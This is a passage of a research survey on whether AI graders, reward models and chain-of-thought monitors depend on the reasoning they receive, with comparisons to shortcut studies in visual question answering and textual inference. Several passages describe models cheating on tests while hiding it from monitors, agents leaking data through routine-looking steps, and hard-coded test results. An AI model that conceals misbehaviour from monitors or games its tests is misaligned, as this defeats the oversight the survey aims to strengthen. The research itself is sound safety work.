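# Whether reward models and AI monitors use the reasoning they are shown

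## What graders are shown and what it means to use it

AI developers often use one language model to grade the work of another, and the grading model may receive both the final answer and the working that led to it. Sometimes the answer is correct but the working is not. For example, a model simplifying 16/64 might cross out both 6s and write 1/4, which is the correct answer reached by an invalid step. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this example to illustrate one of six kinds of unsound working they found behind correct answers from a small mathematics model. A grader that receives both the answer and the working could accept such a solution based on the answer or reject it based on the working.

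Estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude to check the reasoning and found flaws in 26.28% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker and reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The two papers used different models to write and check the solutions, so the gap is hard to interpret. Both estimates also depend on the checker having read the reasoning properly.

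### Reward models, judges and monitors

A grader is any model that scores or classifies another model's output. The reasoning is the text the other model writes before its answer or action, also called its chain of thought.

A reward model is a grader that developers train to give an output a numerical score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Both models received the full written solution, but they were trained on different labels. For the outcome model, a program usually marked the whole solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. The model learned to predict that mark. For the process model, people gave about 800,000 labels to individual steps, marking each step positive, negative or neutral.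 The process model's score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, so five steps with a 0.9 chance each would give 0.59.

"Outcome" therefore describes the label, not the input. An outcome reward model is shown the cancelled sixes, but its training labels would have marked that solution correct, a weakness that Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. Step labels require the grader to judge each step, but they don't guarantee that it judges correctly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current process reward models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. A plain answer checker doesn't use the steps at all. The one used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, verifies only the final answer, according to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025).

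Some reward models write their own critique before they score. GenRM, covered in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), works through a mathematics solution step by step and then derives its score from the probability of a word such as "Yes". This critique is the grader's output, but it is easy to confuse with the reasoning the grader receives as input.

A judge is a general language model prompted to assess whether an output is correct or good. Developers use judges mainly for evaluation, where human graders would be slow and expensive. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed ten judges the question and answer both with and without the reasoning.

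A monitor reads an AI system's reasoning, its actions or both, and flags unwanted behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers report how well monitors perform with actions only, with reasoning only and with the full context. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report all three, and Anthropic publishes a comparison with and without reasoning. People respond to the monitors' verdicts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated layers, from probes of a model's internal activations to an investigative agent, meant to let people step in before an incident grows.

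### What depends on the verdict

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Lightman and colleagues compared their reward models this way on 234 recent exam questions, with 100 samples for each. The process model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome model 63.8%, while choosing the most common answer gave 61.3%. The two large models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

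This kind of best-of-N result counts correct final answers, so the solution with the cancelled sixes would count as a success. A high figure is therefore good evidence that a reward model can pick out right answers, but weak evidence that it does so by following the steps, because a reward model that solved the problem itself and compared answers could score just as well.

In reinforcement learning the stakes are higher, because the score becomes the reward and the trained model shifts towards whatever raises it. Mang and colleagues argue that rewarding only the answer reinforces shortcuts such as recalling a memorised result. They built a reward model that checks the reasoning against a rubric for each problem. Training with it cut "miracle steps", sudden jumps to the right result with no derivation, by 71%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the share of problems with at least one properly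 reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. If a process reward model responded only to the final answer, training with it would teach roughly what a simple answer checker teaches, but the developer would believe that it had taught sound reasoning.

Showing a monitor an agent's reasoning adds no protection if the monitor ignores it. An agent might write out a plan to leak data and then take a first step that looks routine. A monitor that judges only actions will pass that step, even if the text it received states the plan plainly. This does not mean that every grader should respond to reasoning in every role. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning during training can push models to hide bad intentions without changing their behaviour.

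### Information, uplift and reliance

"Does the grader use the reasoning?" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

- **Information:** does the reasoning contain anything that helps to predict the label?
- **Uplift:** does the grader become more accurate when it receives the reasoning in addition to what it otherwise sees?
- **Reliance:** does the verdict change when the reasoning changes and everything else stays fixed?

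Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give the link between information and uplift a precise form. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the label that the monitor should predict. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the prompt. Let δ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor with prompt and reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the prompt alone. Then

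0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

With no information there is no uplift, and with only 0.02 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms) the uplift is at most 20 percentage points. The bound does not guarantee that real monitors achieve any uplift. They can fail because they misread what the reasoning implies about the output, or because they would misjudge the output even if they knew it. Anwar and colleagues call the first problem the information gap and the second elicitation error.

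Uplift also depends on the baseline. The formula's baseline is the prompt alone, whereas Davies and Bearman use actions and Tu and colleagues use the question and answer. In the set-up above, the label depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal grader that already has the output gains nothing from the reasoning. Whether 1/4 is the correct answer for 16/64 does not depend on the cancelled sixes. Reasoning can still help a real grader that cannot work out the answer for itself. It can help any grader when the label concerns the steps themselves, or an influence on the answer that the answer does not reveal. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, monitors with access only to actions did much worse than monitors with the reasoning, and in several cases the reasoning spelled out a link to a planted cue that the final answer omitted.

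For real graders, each of the three properties can hold without the other two:

- **Information alone:** an agent writes that it will hard-code the expected test results, and the monitor's verdict depends only on the code, which it misjudges.
- **Uplift alone:** a judge accepts any answer that comes with reasoning, even interchangeable filler, and its accuracy rises because most answers in the test happen to be right.
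- **Reliance alone:** a judge marks answers down when the reasoning is long, in a test where length has nothing to do with correctness.

In the middle case, the judge responds to the presence of reasoning but not to its content, so a different trace would have the same effect. It must respond to the presence of reasoning because accuracy cannot change unless some verdicts change.

Tu and colleagues found something close to this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small model Qwen3-8B agreed with the true labels 75.2% of the time when it judged answers alone and 94.6% when it also saw the reasoning. But 94.0% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 94.0%. With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 99.0% of the 500 answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without it. On Natural Questions, a factual test where only 23.2% of the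 answers were right, adding reasoning again made the judge more lenient, and its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.2%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the same factual questions rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the reasoning. This gain is harder to attribute to rejecting more answers, since rejecting every answer would have scored 76.8%. GPT-4o scored 74.0% both with and without the reasoning, but its verdicts changed. With the reasoning, it accepted seven fewer wrong answers and rejected seven more right ones, and these changes cancelled out. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a grader ignored the reasoning.

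In the same study, nearly all the judges relied on content that had no bearing on the label. They became more likely to call an answer incorrect when the researchers inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, although the answer itself had not changed.

A poor detection rate does not show that a monitor ignores reasoning, because the reasoning may reveal little. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a programming model to cheat on tests while concealing this in its reasoning, until a fixed monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They then trained the model further so that its reasoning carried more information about its output. The same monitor now caught 37.4%, while its false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Distinguishing uninformative reasoning from a monitor that ignores reasoning will matter more if models become harder to monitor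 through their reasoning as developers scale them up, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts.

### Why faithfulness is a separate question

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Reliance, by contrast, is a property of the grader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Reliance is easier to measure, since an experimenter can edit a grader's input and record the verdict.

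Whether reasoning is faithful to how a model reached its answer is separate from whether a grader uses it. When Mang and colleagues made their mathematics model answer without any working, the right answer appeared among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems on which it had earlier taken miracle steps. The written working may have had little to do with how the model found those answers. A grader can still check whether the working is valid, and should reject it if the task is to reward sound mathematics. Anwar and colleagues also note that a justification composed after the fact may still carry information about the output. Even perfectly faithful reasoning gives no protection if the monitor's verdict does not depend on it.

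### Four kinds of test

A grader's explanation is poor evidence of what influenced its verdict. In the preference tasks of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, models frequently picked the right response but wrote a flawed critique. Researchers therefore change the grader's input to find out what influences its verdict.

A partial-input baseline is a model that researchers train and test on only part of the input, to see how well that part predicts the label. The logic of this method comes from work on textual inference. If the baseline does well, the data contain a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label but isn't what the label should measure. A grader that sees the full input may or may not use this shortcut.

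An ablation removes part of a trained grader's input and measures how its verdicts change. A swap test replaces one part of the input with the same part of another example, for instance by attaching the working from a different problem to the answer 1/4. *C2-Faith* (2026) makes a smaller edit, rewriting a single step in the middle of a verified chain so that it looks plausible but no longer follows. All three judges in that benchmark caught 79.8% of the altered steps. However, a judge that can find a bad step when asked to look for one may still overlook it, or give it too little weight, when the prompt asks only whether the answer is right.

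A balanced set is a test set in which no single part of the input predicts the label. Researchers first worked out the idea for questions about images. If the label is whether the working is sound, the answer 1/4 would appear as often with a valid reduction as with the cancelled sixes, so a grader that looked only at the answer would do no better than chance.

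## Image questions answered without the image

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image, such as "What color is the banana?" A model receives both the image and the question, much as a grader may receive both an answer and the reasoning behind it, but the model can score well using only one of its inputs. Researchers noticed the problem soon after the first large dataset appeared in 2015. They then built tests that a model using only the question was supposed to fail, but later found that some of those tests were also easy to exploit.

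### What the question gives away

Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. To see how much the photographs mattered, they also tested partial-input baselines, which answer without the image. Answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66%, and choosing the most common answer for each type of question scored 37.54%. A neural network given only the question scored 50.39%, and a version that also received the image scored 57.75%. On yes/no questions, the image added about two points, from 78.41% to 80.50%.

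People scored 40.81% without the image, roughly ten points below the question-only network, and 83.30% with it. The network probably did better because, unlike the people, it had trained on thousands of examples showing how questions in this dataset are usually answered, not because it had better common sense.

Researchers call this regularity the language prior, meaning that the wording of a question predicts its answer before anyone looks at the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from the same dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". A model could score 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a" by answering "yes" without reading any further. These patterns arose partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photographs,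 so they asked whether there was a clock tower, for example, mostly when there was one.

The seven-point gain from adding the image shows that the image affected at least some answers. To measure how much the full models relied on the wording, researchers needed data in which the wording did not predict the answer.

### Two images for every question

To keep models from answering from the question alone, Goyal and colleagues paired each question with a second image that had a different answer. The answers had to vary for each question. Even if all answers were equally common across the dataset, a model could still learn that questions beginning "Is there a clock" nearly always have the answer "yes".

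For each photograph, the researchers used an image-recognition network to find the 24 most similar photographs in the collection. Crowd workers saw these along with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "What is the woman doing?" only makes sense for a photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became its label.

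The balance was imperfect. For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 images worked, often because the object was small or the required answer was rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the ten new answers gave the original label again. Still, a question-only model gives the same answer to both images in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong whenever the labels differ.

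Goyal and colleagues took models trained on the original data and tested them on the balanced set. MCB, which had won the 2016 challenge on the original dataset, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and the question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. The gap between them hardly changed (12.2 points before, 12.8 after). This fits the view that MCB had got the lost points from the wording of the questions and that it did use the image, but only modestly. The paired images also look alike, which makes the visual task harder and could explain some of MCB's fall, but it can't explain the fall of the question-only model, which was given no image.

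The pairs also directly measure how much a model relies on the image, since the question stays fixed while the image changes. Another leading model of the time, HieCoAtt, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and answered both correctly in only 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, it gave identical answers in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%. Balanced training helped, but the model still often failed to respond to a difference that people had chosen because it changed the answer.

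### Different answers in training and test

Balancing left one weakness. The training and test questions still had similar answer frequencies, so whatever prior remained in the training data would also pay off in the test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that benefit by dividing the existing data in a new way. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from the original dataset (v1) and one from the balanced dataset (v2). The procedure runs as follows:

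1. Merge the public training and validation data, and group the questions by their opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". A black dog goes into a different group.
2. Go through the groups in turn and put each one in the test set, unless it is already in the training set.
3. Along the way, keep a list of words that occur in the test groups but not yet in the training groups. Find the unassigned group that covers the most words on this list and put it in the training set.
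4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and put everything left over in the training set.

Each combination of question type and answer therefore appears in either the training set or the test set, but not both. In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The third step keeps models from failing for lack of vocabulary. In v2, the training questions contain 99.01% of the content words in the test questions.

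The table compares the two remedies. The balanced-pairs columns show the same trained model's results on both tests. For the VQA-CP columns, Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately for each way of dividing the data.

| Model | Original test | Balanced pairs | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Simple network, question and image | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.61% | 19.73% |
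| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.71% | 36.33% |

On yes/no questions, MCB's accuracy dropped from 77.91% to 41.01%. A model that merely failed to understand the images should score near 50%, so a score well below that suggests that MCB was applying the training prior where it no longer held.

MCB still used the images, however, beating the question-only model by 16.7 points on VQA v2 and by 20.4 on VQA-CP v2. When the image and the prior disagreed, it seems to have often followed the prior. A large drop on VQA-CP is therefore evidence that a model relies on the question's wording, but not that it ignores the image.

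A model can legitimately make some use of a question's wording. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) separates "good" language context, such as knowing that a question about colour calls for the name of a colour, from "bad" language bias, such as assuming that every banana is yellow. A test that penalises all dependence on the question would penalise the good context along with the bias.

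### A branch that absorbs the prior

After VQA-CP was released, many researchers tried to train models that would do well on it. In *Loss re-scaling VQA*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020) sort the methods into two families. One strengthens the model's visual processing. The other adds a second branch that sees only the question and is trained to learn the prior, so that the main model doesn't learn it.

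Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, developed a well-known method of the second kind. The main model gives every possible answer a score, f(v, q), based on the image v and the question q. The question-only branch produces its own output, g(q), and a function σ converts this into a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each answer. During training, the method multiplies the two, answer by answer:

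masked scores = f(v, q) ⊙ σ(g(q)).

Suppose the question is "What color is the banana?" and most bananas in the training data are yellow. The branch learns to give "yellow" a high mask value. When the image shows a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.94. The loss (the error that training reduces) falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from this example. When the banana is green, the mask pushes the prediction towards the wrong answer and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model can reduce that loss only by using evidence in the image that the banana is green. After training, the researchers discard the branch and keep the main model.

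This raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%, but the gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions. On all other questions, which have a far wider range of possible answers, it was almost unchanged (43.20% before, 43.18% after). Cadene and colleagues also compared the image regions that their model weighted most heavily with the regions that people found relevant. The correlation rose only slightly, from 0.431 to 0.443. If the method had taught the model to use images properly, one would expect some improvement on questions about colours and objects, and perhaps a clearer change in the regions it weighted.

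Niu and colleagues kept the question-only branch after training and, for each answer, subtracted the score that the question would produce by itself from the score for the full input. One version raised a common base model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.74% to 49.74% without lowering its accuracy on VQA v2. Here too the gain came mainly from yes/no questions, and accuracy on the "other" questions fell from 46.05% to 45.19%.

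### Gains from knowing how the test was built

Knowing how the test was built helps most on yes/no questions. If the "yes" answers for some question type went into the training set and the "no" answers into the test set, a method can succeed by reversing what it learned. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* with a program that never looked at the image. It read the first few words of a question and drew an answer at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. On VQA-CP v2 it scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, better than every published method in their comparison on both, but it scored 0.02% on the remaining questions.

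Teney and colleagues objected to three common practices. Most methods exploited the known difference between the training and test answers, whether or not their designers intended it. Most researchers also tuned their models on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. They checked performance under ordinary conditions only after retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so they were evaluating a different model from the one they had tested on VQA-CP.

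To show that retraining can hide a loss of accuracy, Teney and colleagues gave a model a second copy of each training question with an image taken from another question, and penalised it for favouring the original answer. They compare this to an earlier textual-inference method that pairs a sentence with a random premise. With a strong penalty, the model reached 55.37% on VQA-CP v2, above the best published figure they list, 52.01%. On held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, the same model's accuracy fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. When the model was retrained on VQA v2, which is the customary check, it lost less than three points.

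With a milder penalty, however, accuracy on the "other" questions rose from 43.95% to 45.99%, while performance on the held-out data fell modestly. Teney and colleagues regard this as a sign of real improvement. They recommend judging methods only on the "other" questions and testing the same model under both conditions.

HINT and SCR train the visual side directly, by making a model more sensitive to the image regions that human annotators marked as important. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, got nearly the same gains with useless annotations, which suggests that the improvement did not come from learning where to look. HINT scored 48.2% with the human annotations, 48.0% with inverted ones that marked irrelevant regions as important, and 48.1% with random ones. SCR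 scored between 49.1% and 49.2% across these conditions, and the base model scored 40.1%.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the training worked by making the models forget the prior. To check this, they tried a method with no visual guidance, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the data and reached 48.9% accuracy. Models trained with human annotations were better than the other variants at basing correct answers on relevant regions, but even HINT did so for only 29.76% of its correct answers. Without the random-annotation control, the accuracy figures would have looked like good evidence that the models were using the images.

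### Replies and harder tests

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that visual grounding methods had not been tested fairly. The models in these experiments received a list of objects that a detector had found in the photograph, not the photograph itself, and the detector often missed or misidentified the object that mattered. On GQA, a dataset with detailed records of what each image contains, only about a quarter of the test questions came with all the relevant visual information, and no training method could make a model use the information missing from the rest.

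Reich and Schultz therefore added the missing objects to the training data and separately examined test questions with complete input. On a test with shifted answer frequencies, the strongest grounding method had raised accuracy only from 43.18% to 44.06% under the usual conditions. Under the corrected conditions, it raised accuracy from 62.54% to 68.84%. Accuracy was 66.40% when the guidance marked objects by location alone, with no check that they were the right objects, so the content of the guidance mattered. Shrestha and colleagues' finding still holds for the experiments they ran, but it doesn't show that better visual guidance is useless in general.

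In *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020), Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues replaced the test. They left the GQA training set unchanged and singled out answers that are rare in their context, such as "blue" for the color of a rose. They did this for both the validation and test sets, so researchers no longer had a reason to tune on the test set. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the bias-reduction methods tried on this benchmark raised accuracy on the rare answers.

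*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadene and colleagues, 2021) describes shortcuts that combine both inputs, for instance when a certain word in the question and a certain object in the image usually go with one answer. A question-only baseline cannot detect such a shortcut, and balancing the answers against the question may not remove it. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues searched the VQA v2 training data for simple rules of this kind and built a test from cases where the rules give the wrong answer. Even the leading models did poorly, and existing methods for reducing bias were largely ineffective. Similarly, a grader could look at both the answer and the reasoning but respond only to some superficial match between them.

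### Recent models with the image withheld

Present-day vision-language models learn from far more data than the systems of 2016, but they too can answer many image questions blind. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, they also give figures that allow a direct comparison:

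| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy), without → with image | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), without → with image | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), without → with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% → 61.5% | 43.9% → 65.5% | 47.9% → 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% → 63.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 49.6% → 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% → 68.8% | 37.9% → 77.8% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

The share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the image overstates how much the text reveals, because the questions are multiple-choice and guessing would score 20–25%. Accuracy without the image is still well above that in nearly every case. Gemini 3 Pro's results conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model's accuracy without the image was higher than the gain from adding it. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without the image and gained 36.7 points with it, and on MedXpertQA-MM the gain was also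 larger than the score without the image.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The approach is the same as in the 2015 question-only baseline, but the result is stronger.

How researchers withhold the image affects their results. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. When they didn't mention the missing image, it usually answered as though it had seen one. A blind test that announces the missing input may therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text. The same caution applies to tests that remove the reasoning from a grader's input.

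As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% *with* the images, which is below chance. The cleaned set resembles VQA-CP in that each model's blind answer to every remaining question is wrong by construction. A low score may partly mean that the model still tends to give its blind answer when it has the image, and a developer who knew how the set was built could raise the score by steering the model away from that answer.

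Blind accuracy also depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which controls how the questions are phrased, six smaller open models scored between 1% and 9% without the image. But a low blind score may not last. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) points out that a blind test does not show which questions a model could answer blind after learning that test's patterns. It recommends that designers train a text-only model on part of the test set, test it on the rest, and repeat this until every question has a score for how guessable it is.

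*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a single response doesn't show whether a model used the image it was given, because an answer based on the text may describe the picture just as confidently as one based on the image. The study compares each model's responses to the same question with and without the image, then tests whether the model's internal activations reveal which answers depended little on the image.

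## Textual inference with half the input withheld

In textual inference, a model reads a premise, takes it as true, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

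These sentences come from the instructions for SNLI, a 2015 dataset of about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers were shown the caption of a photograph as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets about two thirds of SNLI right, even though the label describes the relation between the two sentences and the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. As with image questions answered without the image, this reveals a problem with the data. Researchers took longer to work out what it implies about models that read both sentences.

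### Ten datasets without the premise

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, took a neural network design commonly used for the task, removed the part that reads the premise, and trained the rest on the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of the ten, this hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always giving the most common label (the majority class). The table shows four of those six (SNLI, MultiNLI, SPR and SciTail) and two datasets where the model did no better (SICK and MPE).

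| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Majority class | Hypothesis only | Best published result with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote one for each label | 34.28% | 69.00% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI | As SNLI, with more varied premises | 35.45% | 55.52% | 80.6% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 65.44% | 86.57% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 60.04% | 66.56% | 77.3% |
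| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.87% | 56.87% | 84.6% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.40% | 42.40% | 56.3% |

On SPR, the model without the premise beat every published system that had it.

In SNLI, single words gave away many of the labels. For each word w and label l, Poliak and colleagues calculated

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, "alone" 0.90 and "sleeping" 0.88. Most of the premises describe people doing things, so a worker in a hurry could contradict almost any of them by writing that the person was asleep. In MPE, where the baseline gained nothing, the frequent words were much less informative.

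Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, independently found the same problem and traced some of the patterns to the workers' instructions. "Animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment and clauses of purpose pointed to neutral, as in the example about the dogs. Length also helped distinguish the two labels, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer.

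Some clues came from grammar or general knowledge rather than particular words. In another of the ten datasets, FN+, a program replaced one word of the premise with a possible paraphrase. Bad replacements often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", so good grammar predicted entailment. In SPR, the model could use general knowledge. It correctly accepted a hypothesis that experts were sentient and rejected one that a campaign was. Poliak and colleagues find this less troubling than a quirk of the data, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. But readers can't tell from the accuracy figure whether a model used such knowledge or a quirk.

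Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the shortcuts stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the resulting hypotheses. The classifiers reached 86–96%, compared with 72% on SNLI. In a training set of about 134,000 pairs, GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity. A simple classifier that used only ten chosen words as features scored above 60% on each model's data.

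### What a high score proves

A high hypothesis-only score proves that a model *could* do well on a dataset without reading the premise, but not that models trained on both sentences ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues came close to drawing the stronger conclusion. They divided the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. ESIM, a leading model that read both sentences, scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. The researchers took this gap as evidence that such models rely heavily on shortcuts.

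The gap fits that reading, but a model that always agreed with the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the hard pairs. ESIM scored 71.3% on them, which suggests that it made considerable use of the premise. The hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. Someone who never sees the context has to cheat, but someone who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly. To find out whether models given the full input had learned to use the context, they changed the premise and checked whether the answer changed.

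They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on both sentences, which scored 91%. They then selected test pairs likely to contain a shortcut, meaning pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly. They left each hypothesis unchanged and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise that placed her in a lush green field. The new premise put her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entailed the hypothesis. One author made the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

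This gave 300 edited SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. The full-input model's accuracy on them was as follows:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that ignored the premise would repeat its earlier answer and fail on every pair it had originally got right. The full-input model averaged about 73%. The word-counting model scored 16% even with both sentences, so individual words in the new premises were not enough to predict the answer. The full-input model scored about 75% on another 300 examples from a related task, in which a model judges whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

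Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but the change from neutral to entailment is a clear exception. Typical neutral hypotheses add details that a caption rarely confirms, so the model may have learned to label such hypotheses "neutral" and kept doing so after the edits. The edits may also have left more doubt about whether the hypothesis had to be true. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude, more cautiously than their title, that a strong partial-input baseline is an "agnostic warning sign", which shows that a model might be ignoring the context but doesn't prove it.

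An earlier experiment of the same kind gave a less favourable result. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two labels. BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, had been trained on all of SNLI. It scored 90.4% on the original pairs but 54.3% on pairs in which workers had revised only the premise.

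That is still more than a model could achieve without the premise. Each hypothesis in the revised set appears with two different premises and two different labels, so a model that ignored the premise could get at most half of the pairs right. The hypothesis-only model of Kaushik and colleagues got only 15.4% right. It had scored 69.0% on the original pairs, and whenever its original answer was right, that answer was wrong for both revised versions. In the remaining 31% of cases, its answer would match one of the two new labels, which predicts an accuracy of about 15.5%.

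BERT therefore used the premise, but much less dependably than its 90.4% suggests. The two experiments used different models and different editors, so it isn't clear why RoBERTa did better. Both show that reliance on the premise is a matter of degree, which a hypothesis-only score could not have revealed.

Training on revised pairs increased that reliance, much as balanced pairs did for image questions. With about 8,300 training pairs in each case, mixing in revised examples raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered its accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) instead gives less weight in training to examples with strong shortcuts. Removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 percentage points. However, the ordinary SNLI test rewards the same shortcuts,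 so we can't tell from this figure whether the model relied on them less.

### What a low score leaves open

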